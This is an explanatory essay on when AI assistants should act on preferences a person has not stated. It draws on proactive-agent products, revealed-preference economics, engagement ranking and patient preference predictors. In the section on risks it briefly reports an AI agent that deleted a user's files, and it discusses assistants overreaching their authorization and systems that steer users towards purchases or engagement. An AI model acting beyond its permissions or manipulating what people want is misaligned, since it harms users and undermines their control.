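# When an AI Should Act on Predicted Preferences a Person Has Not Expressed

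## What it means to act on a preference nobody has stated

For most of their history, AI assistants waited for instructions. Newer ones, with access to a person's email, calendar and payment accounts, also send reminders, draft replies, look for cheaper deals and offer to buy things without being asked. Researchers call this behaviour proactive. It relies on predicted preferences, which are a system's estimates of what a person wants when the person has not said so. The difficulty is knowing when such an estimate is a good enough reason to act.

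Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's morning flight while she is asleep. Her assistant can read the cancellation notice in her inbox and has a way to pay for a new flight. Several later flights still have seats, but they may soon sell out. Airlines have cancelled on her three times before, and each time she took the earliest replacement. She has never told the assistant what to do about cancellations. Should it book the earliest seat? Her past choices suggest she would take that flight, but three cases are very few to judge from.

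### Proactive acts and instructions

Whether the booking would be proactive depends on what the traveller has already told the assistant. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), defines a proactive act relative to the current instruction, which can be an explicit request or an automation rule the person set up earlier. The system must add something the instruction did not entail, such as an opportunity to help, a moment to step in or a commitment to some outside action. It must also have had a real alternative, such as staying silent, and must have chosen the act based on its estimates of the person's aims, the situation and the consequences. Choosing the wording or the search path for something the person already asked for does not count.

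This is why a timer is not proactive, even though it goes off on its own. The person set the time and the alarm in advance and left the system nothing to choose. More elaborate rules work the same way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when something changes in a connected app, with the person specifying what to follow and what to do with each update. If the traveller had set up a rule to book the earliest replacement after any cancellation, the overnight booking would only carry out her instruction.

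Many real cases fall in between. "Get me to the conference by Thursday" leaves open whether to book, wait or ask first, and Tang and colleagues accept that a system deciding whether to carry out or clarify a vague request can be proactive. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) explains one current product with the example of a standing assignment to watch someone's internet bill. The assistant could flag a price rise, which the person clearly asked for, and then look for a better deal, which arguably goes beyond the request.

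Tang and colleagues also require that the system's objective include a benefit to the shared task or one that the user would endorse. That would exclude an unasked nudge that benefits only the seller. But the person who receives a nudge often can't tell whether it benefits only the seller, so it is safer to drop the condition. A proactive act is then a question, suggestion or action that the system chose to start and that no instruction or preset rule required.

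### The four options

An AI has other options besides booking and not booking. Tang and colleagues distinguish four modes: silent, ask, assist and act ("suggest" is a plainer word for "assist").

| Option | What the system does | The cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Nothing visible, though it can keep observing | The traveller finds the airline's email when she wakes |
| Ask | Seeks a goal, a fact, a preference or an authorization | A text message asking whether to book the earliest seat |
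| Suggest | Offers information or a draft that the person can reject | A list of replacements with a booking form filled in |
| Act | Uses tools, spends money or changes something in the world | A paid seat on the earliest flight |

A system can work without saying anything to the user. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a level of involvement called "prepare", at which the agent gathers or organises material without presenting it or changing anything. In one example, which is close to the traveller's case, the agent works out a rebooking while the user sleeps and books the flight only after the user approves it the next morning. This works if the seat is still available by then.

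The same guess can support any of the four options. In October 2026 OpenAI added a feature to Codex, its coding tool, that predicts the user's next message and places it in the message box. Pressing Tab accepts the text, but the user still has to send it. A version that sent the message automatically would use the same prediction but be a much bolder product. So the accuracy of a prediction isn't enough to decide what to do with it; that also depends on how bad a mistake would be under each option.

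### Four senses of "preference"

It is also not obvious what the assistant would be guessing. Suppose the traveller once ticked a box on a travel form to say that she dislikes early departures. That is a stated preference, meaning what a person says they want. Her three rebookings suggest the opposite and are evidence of a revealed preference, which is what an observer infers from a person's choices.

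Neither of these has to match her endorsed preference, the one she would stand by after informed reflection. Perhaps all three earlier trips were for work, with a meeting on arrival, and this one is a holiday. If she considered this, she might well choose the later flight for the extra sleep.

A predicted preference is an estimate of one of the things she wants, not an additional one, and it matters a lot which one it estimates. A model that learns well from past bookings will predict bookings, but it may not predict what she would endorse. Tang and colleagues separate the two in their formal model, with one variable for the user's goals and preferences and another for the long-term outcomes that the user endorses. The system does not observe either variable directly.

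### Wanting, timing and permission

Even if the assistant correctly predicts that the traveller wants the earliest seat, it still has to know whether to act now and whether it is allowed to. What she wants, when to act and whether the assistant has permission are separate questions that need different evidence. Past bookings bear on what she wants, while the hour, her being asleep and how fast seats are selling bear on timing. Only something she has authorized bears on permission. People easily confuse these questions because a good human assistant seems to answer them all at once.

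Tang and colleagues build this separation into their mathematics. At each moment *t* the system faces a hidden state with five parts:

*s*ₜ = (*x*ₜ, *g*ₜ, *n*ₜ, *w*ₜ, *e*ₜ)

Here *x* is the environment and the progress of the task, *g* the person's goals and preferences, *n* the need and its urgency, *w* the person's attention and interruptibility, and *e* the long-term outcomes they endorse. The system can't see this state, so it keeps a probability for each possible version of it, given the history *h* of everything observed so far:

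*b*ₜ(*s*) = P(*s*ₜ = *s* | *h*ₜ)

Permission sits outside this estimate, in a ledger κ that records what the person has authorized, for what purpose and until when. The ledger has its own update rule:

κₜ₊₁ = K(κₜ, *a*ₜ, *f*ₜᵖᵉʳᵐ)

The rule K takes as input the current ledger, the system's latest action *a* and a restricted kind of feedback, *f*ᵖᵉʳᵐ. This feedback contains only verified events in which the person gives consent, changes its scope or withdraws it. Anything else the person does, including accepting or rejecting an offer, changes the probabilities but not the ledger.

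If the traveller takes the earliest replacement a fourth time, the assistant can be more confident about what she wants, but it has no more permission than before. "She would surely say yes" is another prediction about her. If the assistant books on that basis, it overreaches, meaning that it acts outside what she authorized, whether or not it does harm. What counts as authorization is harder to settle than this example suggests. An assistant can also have permission to do something the person no longer wants. She might have authorized rebookings up to a certain price and then, the evening before, lost her reason to travel.

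Some evidence suggests that people care about permission separately from results. Oh and colleagues gave 30 participants scenarios and found that trust fell sharply after the agent intervened more or less than the user wanted just once, even when it completed the task correctly. Returning to the preferred level of intervention did not necessarily restore trust. A study of 30 people judging scenarios can't establish how large the effect would be with their own money and flights, but its direction is consistent with a distinction between permission and results.

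The same researchers tested 23 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it, in simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days. Scores for anticipating needs and doing the work correctly were only weakly correlated with scores for acting at the right time (r = 0.31) and for keeping to the user's preferred level of intervention (r = 0.34).

### What assistants do unasked in late 2026

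OpenAI took an early step in September 2025 when it released Pulse, which gives ChatGPT users regular personalised updates without their having to request each one. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* presented it as the start of a move from answering questions to working on the user's behalf. Within about a year, two much more capable products were on sale.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that remembers what matters to a person, makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details the person mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or take account of friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts after a month and a half.

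The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, reported that more than 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one prompt and more than 4 million used it in some way. So roughly a million people a week used Muse without prompting it, presumably by reading or approving what it brought them. According to the Ukrainian report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily.

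OpenAI followed with a rival product, Dots, on 29 September 2026, available on some of its more expensive plans. A dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer. Since 28 October, some US subscribers have received unprompted text messages from their dots. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan; access had previously required a $100 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

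All of this requires a great deal of access. Muse can connect to apps for email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home, and the person chooses which (Fox Business, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*). Dots launched with the ability to connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*) and can now sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

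Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, is designed to separate access from permission to act. People can let it read their mail without letting it send any, and a separate program called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta's executives said people who have to approve every small step may start approving reflexively. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the person has authorized them, and asks about sensitive ones such as purchases.

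Under rules like these, the assistant in the flight example would prepare a booking and ask the traveller to approve it. But she is asleep, so she won't answer a message sent overnight unless it wakes her. The approval rule covers permission, but not whether a seat on the earliest flight justifies waking her at three in the morning.

### The case for anticipation and the case against it

The simplest argument for anticipation is that giving instructions takes effort, and sometimes people can't give them at all. Google Research's *Sensible Agent*, a project on assistants in augmented-reality glasses, points out that spoken commands can be awkward in company and mentally taxing when time is short. Tang and colleagues add that a person may not notice a need, or put it into words, in time. The television refund is an example, since hardly anyone thinks to check the price of something they already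 own. The traveller is another, since she is asleep during the hours when an instruction would be most useful. People also seem fairly forgiving of help that doesn't interrupt them. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues often turned down assistance that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it when the agent worked during inactive periods, even if they then had to correct the result.

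Wrong guesses, however, create work even when they do no damage, because somebody has to read, reject or repair the result. Some do cause damage. Axios recounts how Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw access to her email, and the agent deleted files from her Mac. Acting on predictions can also be intrusive. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* asked how often anyone wants a language model to interrupt them, and letting the system see more of a person's life, the obvious remedy for bad guesses, makes the intrusion worse. Influence is harder to detect than damage or intrusion. Meta says that it keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems, but a company that takes a cut of purchases earns more when its agent suggests buying something. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reported that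 Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. This suggests a motive for steering users but doesn't prove that it happens. A system can also shape what people want without such a motive, by acting on its own predictions. If the assistant books the earliest seat after each of the next ten cancellations and the traveller goes along with it, her record will show thirteen early flights, of which she chose three.

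## What a person's words and behaviour reveal about what they want

The traveller's ticked box and her three rebookings give her assistant conflicting evidence about early flights. Economists have argued since the 1930s about how far to trust what people say and how far to trust what they do, and much of the software that learns from behaviour is based on the view that behaviour is more reliable.

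### Choices as evidence

Paul Samuelson proposed the idea of revealed preference in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by ordinal utility, a ranking of options in the buyer's mind that nobody could observe. *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference* (Sakai, 2022) presents Samuelson's idea as a bold challenge to that doctrine. Martins explains that, under Samuelson's method, the economist instead starts with observed choices, checks whether they satisfy certain axioms of consistency, and then works out which preferences would fit them. One such axiom is that someone who buys tea when she could have bought coffee should not buy coffee on another day when she could have bought tea.

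Inferring what people want from their behaviour suits software because it doesn't require access to their minds. Bookings and clicks leave records that software can use without asking anyone a question.

Sen was an early critic of revealed preference theory, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Hédoin, in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, attributes to Sen the claims that preference and choice are different things and that an analysis of choosing has to include external factors. If the traveller's employer required her to take the first available flight, her three bookings would be consistent but would mostly be evidence about her employer. Samuelson's modern defenders reply that the theory has always been compatible with people having motives. That may be good enough for an economist who wants to describe the demand for seats,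 but it is less useful to an assistant, because her motive on those work trips determines whether she will want the same thing on holiday.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions under which a person's choices are a poor guide to her real interests: she accepted a default, the decision was complicated, she had little experience with such decisions, somebody was marketing to her, or the costs and benefits came at different times.

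Most of their evidence concerns retirement saving, and the effect of defaults is the most striking. Four companies switched from asking new employees to sign up for a savings plan to enrolling them automatically and letting them opt out. Six months after joining the company, between 25% and 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when enrolment was automatic. The employees' tastes are unlikely to have differed that much. When another company set no default and asked employees to decide by a deadline, enrolment was higher than under sign-up but lower than under automatic enrolment.

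A person's inexperience can mislead an observer just as badly. New credit-card holders pay about four times as much in fees as people who have held a card for at least four years. A model trained only on data from new holders' first months might infer that they were happy to pay $30 for the convenience of paying late, when most of them hadn't yet learned to manage the account.

Timing can make a person's plans differ from her behaviour even when her tastes stay the same. Beshears and colleagues imagine a task that takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units one period later. Suppose that a person counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value. In advance, the task seems worth doing, since ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = +1. On the day itself, the effort is immediate and counts in full, so she puts the task off, since ½ × 6 − 4 = −1. She would plan the task every week and skip it every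 week. An assistant would conclude that she wanted to do it if it learned from her calendar, but that she didn't if it learned from her behaviour.

### Words as evidence

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want, but economists have traditionally distrusted the answers because people don't have to act on them. Some evidence supports this distrust. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of surveyed employees said they were saving too little. A third of those said they planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Similarly, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit.

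The savers' answers have at least two possible explanations. The savers may have been describing the people they would like to be, or they may have meant what they said and failed to foresee how the task would seem when the time came. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help them rather than only forecast next month's contributions, because a person who sincerely means to save might welcome a reminder or an automatic increase, while a person who was only being agreeable would find them a nuisance.

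Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that people's circumstances can stop them from acting on what they value, and that they may be trading one value off against another. An employee with a sick parent might sincerely want to save and still save nothing. So a gap between words and behaviour isn't always evidence against what a person says they want.

Stated preferences are also vague. An AI can't tell from the traveller's tick which hours count as early, how much she would pay to avoid them, or whether arriving a day late would be worse. She probably wasn't thinking of a cancelled flight when she ticked the box. Sometimes she may have no definite answer to give. Li cites a study by Cettolin and Riedl in which roughly half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

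Beshears and colleagues nevertheless argue that self-reports should carry some weight, because it would be strange to work out what a person wants without considering her own view. You can also ask people about their preferences before there is any behaviour to observe. For example, you can ask someone four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat.

A person's answers can also help an assistant interpret their choices. People who had picked low-fee index funds were more confident in their decision than people who had picked high-fee ones, so low confidence may identify choices that deserve less weight. The assistant might learn more by asking the traveller whether she had a meeting to get to each time she booked than by seeing a fourth booking.

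### How software turns choices into probabilities

A system that learns from behaviour can't insist on perfect consistency, since real people don't always pick the option they like best. The most common way to allow for this in machine learning is a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss under the name of Boltzmann rationality:

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β × *U*(*c*))

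The probability that a person chooses option *c* is proportional to exp(β*U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is the utility she expects from *c* and β is how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers have applied the same formula to people's direct comparisons between two options, including those developers use to train language models.

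Suppose the traveller had two seats to choose from each time, and the later one has a utility of 0 for her. Under one hypothesis the earlier seat is worth +1 to her, and under the other it is worth −1. The assistant considers the two hypotheses equally likely before it looks at her bookings.

If the earliest seat is worth +1 to her, the formula gives a probability of eᵝ/(1 + eᵝ) that she chooses it. If it is worth −1, the probability is 1/(1 + eᵝ). The first probability is eᵝ times the second, so each time she books the earliest seat, the odds that it is worth +1 rather than −1 are multiplied by eᵝ. If the odds start even, they are e³ᵝ to 1 after three bookings.

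| Assumed β | Chance of choosing the earliest seat if she prefers it | Probability that she prefers it, after three such choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

The bookings are the same in every row. Most of the difference between a hesitant assistant and a nearly certain one comes from an assumption about how consistent she is. At β = 0.2, the assistant would need fifteen such bookings to reach the 95% it reaches with three at β = 1.

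A system can't determine the right β from the bookings alone. Perfect consistency best fits three identical choices, so estimating β from them would make the system more overconfident. And because the formula multiplies β by utility, it predicts the same choices for an erratic chooser with a strong preference as for a reliable chooser with a weak one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even an observer who prefers simpler explanations can't rule out that people systematically choose what they like least. In the flight example, this means setting β to −1, and the same three bookings then imply a 95% probability that she prefers the later seat. Nobody would believe this, but the reason to reject it has to come from outside the booking data.

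A low β doesn't solve the problem of defaults, because the formula treats mistakes as random noise that cancels out as choices accumulate, while a default pushes every choice the same way. Suppose the airline's app preselected the earliest seat, and that she accepts whatever is preselected nine times out of ten and otherwise chooses as the formula predicts with β = 1. She would then book the earliest seat about 97% of the time if she preferred it and about 93% of the time if she didn't. Three bookings of that seat would raise the probability that she prefers it from 50% to only about 54%, and fifteen would raise it to only 67%. After fifteen, an assistant that didn't know about the preselection would be almost completely certain that she preferred it.

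A preference on work trips may also not carry over to a holiday. If the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that it does, and would put the odds at 50% if it doesn't, its 95% confidence falls to about 82% (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%). The 70% is another guess that the assistant can't check against the bookings, since all three were for work.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the formula with models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Such models give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation, so a rebooking the traveller made on her phone in a queue would count for less than one she had thought about over dinner. This seems like an improvement, but the assistant would need to know how long she had thought about each booking.

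### Impulse and reflection

A person can also choose consistently and still regret it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. It is unclear whether the host should refill it, because the guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

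They turn this into a model of a person scrolling through posts or videos. Her reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while she is still interested, and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability *q* that she remains interested. Her impulsive self complicates matters. With probability *p* an item hooks her, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. If she opens the app at all, the expected number of items she views, *T*, and her expected net benefit, *S*, are:

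*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session she wanted, and the second covers the part after she had had enough. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app, and won't open it if *S* is negative.

Suppose *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so she wants to see five items on average, and the platform makes its content increasingly moreish.

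| Moreishness *p* | Average items viewed | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform observes only the middle column. Engagement nearly triples while her benefit falls by nine-tenths, and then she quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. But a session of 14 items would give her a benefit of 28 if *p* were 0 and her interest lasted long enough for her to want them all.

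This can happen even when a platform is trying to make its users happy, as the one in the model is. Its mistake is to assume that people who stay longer are getting more out of it. That assumption works reasonably well if no content is very moreish and every item has about the same value.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out whether those conditions hold. If users viewed 14 items but say they meant to view five, the platform learns something about *p* that it could not have learned from any amount of viewing data. It doesn't need to survey everyone, because it can use a small number of answers to judge how much to trust a large amount of behavioural data.

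The model assumes that the reflective self is the real one. That's plausible for a guest who wishes the chips were gone, but less obvious for someone whose plans are all work and who enjoys being distracted from them. We would also need data to tell whether engagement differs from stated preference on a real platform, since this is only a model.

### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected tweet ratings from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's main timeline ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each participant's main timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts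 the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Some took part more than once, giving 1,730 completed surveys in total.

Using real users' timelines matters because audits often rely on automated accounts instead. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a later study that reuses the data, describes a common objection to such audits. The objection is that a ranking algorithm partly reflects what it has learned from its users' behaviour, so an audit that ignores that behaviour can't measure what the algorithm adds.

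Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking selected angrier and more divisive tweets than the chronological list did. Anger in the tweets was 0.47 standard deviations (SD) higher, and hostility towards the reader's political opponents was 0.24 SD higher. Readers also felt angrier (0.27 SD) and thought worse of their opponents (0.17 SD).

Overall, participants liked the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more, by 0.06 SD. Among political tweets, they liked the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So engagement was a weak guide to what people said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

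This fits the model of a divided user but doesn't show that impulse was the cause. Some people may read infuriating political tweets because they think they ought to know what the other side is doing, and still answer "no" when asked in a survey if they want more.

The researchers then ranked tweets by stated preference, keeping the ten that each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and happier than the engagement timeline, but it was less partisan mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When asked what they want to see, people may choose a more comfortable feed with fewer posts from their political opponents.

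The extra exposure to the reader's own side may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without that extra exposure. But this version adds the researchers' own judgment about what is good for people, so it no longer simply gives them what they ask for.

The exploratory reranking used only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study provides little evidence about how their preferences would change over months of either ranking.

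### Whether preferences are the right target

All of this assumes that a person's preferences are the right target and that the difficulty is in measuring them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem goes beyond measurement. They call the usual approach to AI alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) "preferentist", because it assumes that preferences adequately represent values and aims to satisfy those preferences.

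They object first that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from values such as health, honesty or family. A preference only ranks one option above another, and without the reasons for the ranking, a system can't tell how to extend it to a new situation. The traveller's bookings have this problem, since "she likes to get there early" and "she had a meeting" could both explain them but imply different flights for a holiday.

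Their second objection is that some options may not have a ranking. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. A utility function has to assign each option a number, and a system that maximises it could push her towards one before she has formed a view.

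Preferences also differ between contexts and change over time, sometimes because of the AI system itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and asks which layer should have authority. For example, if an employee plans to save but doesn't, more data about what she does each month won't settle whether her plan or her behaviour should count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants and avoid carrying her preferences from one context to another without good reason. It would help her make hard choices without making them for her, respect the values behind her requests, and take other people into account. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism that present methods treat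 preferences as homogeneous and static.

An assistant could meet every one of these standards and still not know whether the traveller would rather leave at seven or at eleven. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that assistants must still learn each user's preferences, but treat this as separate from learning how to help in light of them. They also accept numerical utilities in narrow settings where people readily trade one value off against another, such as travel planning.

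I think that leaves less disagreement than the paper's title suggests.

Their argument is compatible with the assistant estimating that she prefers the earliest seat. But it is a reason not to treat that estimate as a fact about what is good for her, or extend it from work trips to a holiday without further evidence.

Beshears and colleagues reach a similar position about governments. They think a government should offer advice, or a default that people can refuse, only where several measures of what people want agree, and should withdraw where the measures conflict. The traveller's ticked box conflicts with her bookings, so by that standard the assistant shouldn't book based on her bookings alone, even if its formula gives a probability of 95%. But unlike most governments, the assistant can ask her which one reflects what she wants.

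## How accurately unstated preferences can be predicted

The traveller's assistant can ask her what she wants, even if it has to wait until morning, but a doctor can't ask a patient in a coma. If the patient left no instructions, somebody has to guess what he would have wanted. This happens often enough that medical researchers have decades of evidence on how accurate these guesses are.

When a patient can't make a medical decision, most American states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment.

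### How often relatives guess correctly

Researchers can't check a surrogate's guess against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so they use hypothetical cases. They might ask a man whether he would want resuscitation if a stroke had left him in a coma, and separately ask his wife to predict his answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 such studies with 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time.

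Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives assigned by law. The evidence on discussing treatment wishes beforehand is mixed. Such discussions didn't help in these studies, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were noticeably more accurate.

A stranger who knew only what most people want would also get many of the answers right, so the 68% does not measure how well relatives know each other. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patients and their surrogates, the patients imagined having a stroke and chose between a clot-dissolving drug and various alternatives. The last column below shows how often a stranger would have been right by always naming the more popular option.

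| Choice offered | Surrogates correct | Stranger correct |
|---|---|---|
| The drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a place in a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

The stranger wins every time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the surrogates agreed with their own patients, and *p*ₑ is how often they would have agreed if paired with patients at random. For the choice between the drug and no treatment, *p*ₒ is 0.96 and *p*ₑ is 0.951, so κ is only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a fourth choice, about joining a different kind of trial, κ is −0.02, which means that patients' own surrogates did no better than randomly assigned ones would have.

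Shalowitz and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a larger set of scenarios. Their rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual patient. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both did better than 68%, probably because the scenarios that allowed a comparison were easier than the rest.

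### Predictors built from data

If a rule that crude can predict a patient's choices as accurately as a wife or son can, a better rule might be more accurate than they are. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the Patient Preference Predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and record characteristics such as their age, religion and education. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would probably choose.

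*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the first proof of concept using machine learning, came more than a decade later. It used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added details of the person's individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. That would be much better than guessing if half the participants wanted resuscitation, but barely better than always predicting "yes" if 70% did.

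A more ambitious idea is to train a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Earp and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called it the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) answers critics of the P4 and acknowledges that nobody has yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype.

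*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, gives some idea of how much personal data such a model would need. The researchers asked GPT-4 to predict which of two treatments a patient would choose, when the treatments differed in expected survival, health side effects and cost. They generated the 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people who had had cancer. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of the others correctly. With ten examples it predicted 64% correctly, and with five only 53%, barely better than chance. Choosing a flight is simpler than choosing a cancer treatment, but the traveller's assistant has only three examples.

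### Accuracy and autonomy

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others ought to do what the patient would have decided. A predictor that was right more often than relatives would give a better answer to the factual question, but its accuracy wouldn't establish the moral claim.

Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of older, highly educated Native American men would refuse antibiotics in that condition, their system would treat this as strong evidence that he would refuse too. Critics object that this is the wrong kind of evidence. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues from autonomy that a decision about a patient's treatment should depend on his own values, and his race,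 age and income are not his values. Even if he would have refused, it probably wouldn't have been because similar men usually refuse.

Earp and colleagues reply that people can respect a patient's wishes without knowing the reasons for them. If a patient wants doctors to stop treatment once his chance of recovery falls below 25%, knowing this helps, even if nobody can explain why he picked that number. They also doubt that surrogates know much about a patient's reasons, given how often surrogates guess wrong.

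This is a good reply when the prediction covers the exact decision doctors face. It is weaker when the circumstances differ, for the same reason that the traveller's work trips are a poor guide to her holiday. A man who refused ventilators because his brother spent months on one might not mind needing one for two days after surgery.

P4 could help here, since it would draw on what the patient himself wrote. In an example from Earp and colleagues, a man called John emailed a friend in 1990 that he would never want to live on unable to communicate, as the friend's father was doing after a stroke. John's family could check that the email exists and decide how much weight to give it after so many years. The email would be useful evidence about John even if it hadn't led the model to its prediction.

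*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if there is relevant evidence about a person, such as an email, people can use it directly, and if there isn't, a personalised model has nothing personal to base its prediction on. This seems too simple, because much of the evidence may be in thousands of messages that no relative has time to read, and finding the relevant ones would be useful. But a search tool could do that without predicting anything, so the argument still casts some doubt on the more ambitious claims for P4.

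The quality of the data is another problem. People post flattering versions of themselves on social media, and Earp and colleagues concede that such posts may misrepresent what someone values. They point out that people also do this in formal care planning, for example by playing up their religious or family values.

Ballantyne and Style, two of the commentators Earp and colleagues discuss, suggest having P4 draft a person's advance directive while she can still read and correct it. This would avoid much of the dispute, because the prediction would become a stated preference before anyone had to rely on it. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project moving in a similar direction, with a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities by taking them through structured scenarios.

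Families may also care about who decides, however accurate the prediction is. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. Even a correct prediction is not consent, although the law sometimes presumes consent that nobody has given.

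### Language models that imitate individuals

Outside medicine, researchers can ask people whether a prediction about them was right. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans at length and built language-model agents to answer survey questions as those people would. Earp and colleagues cite the agents' accuracy as about 85%.

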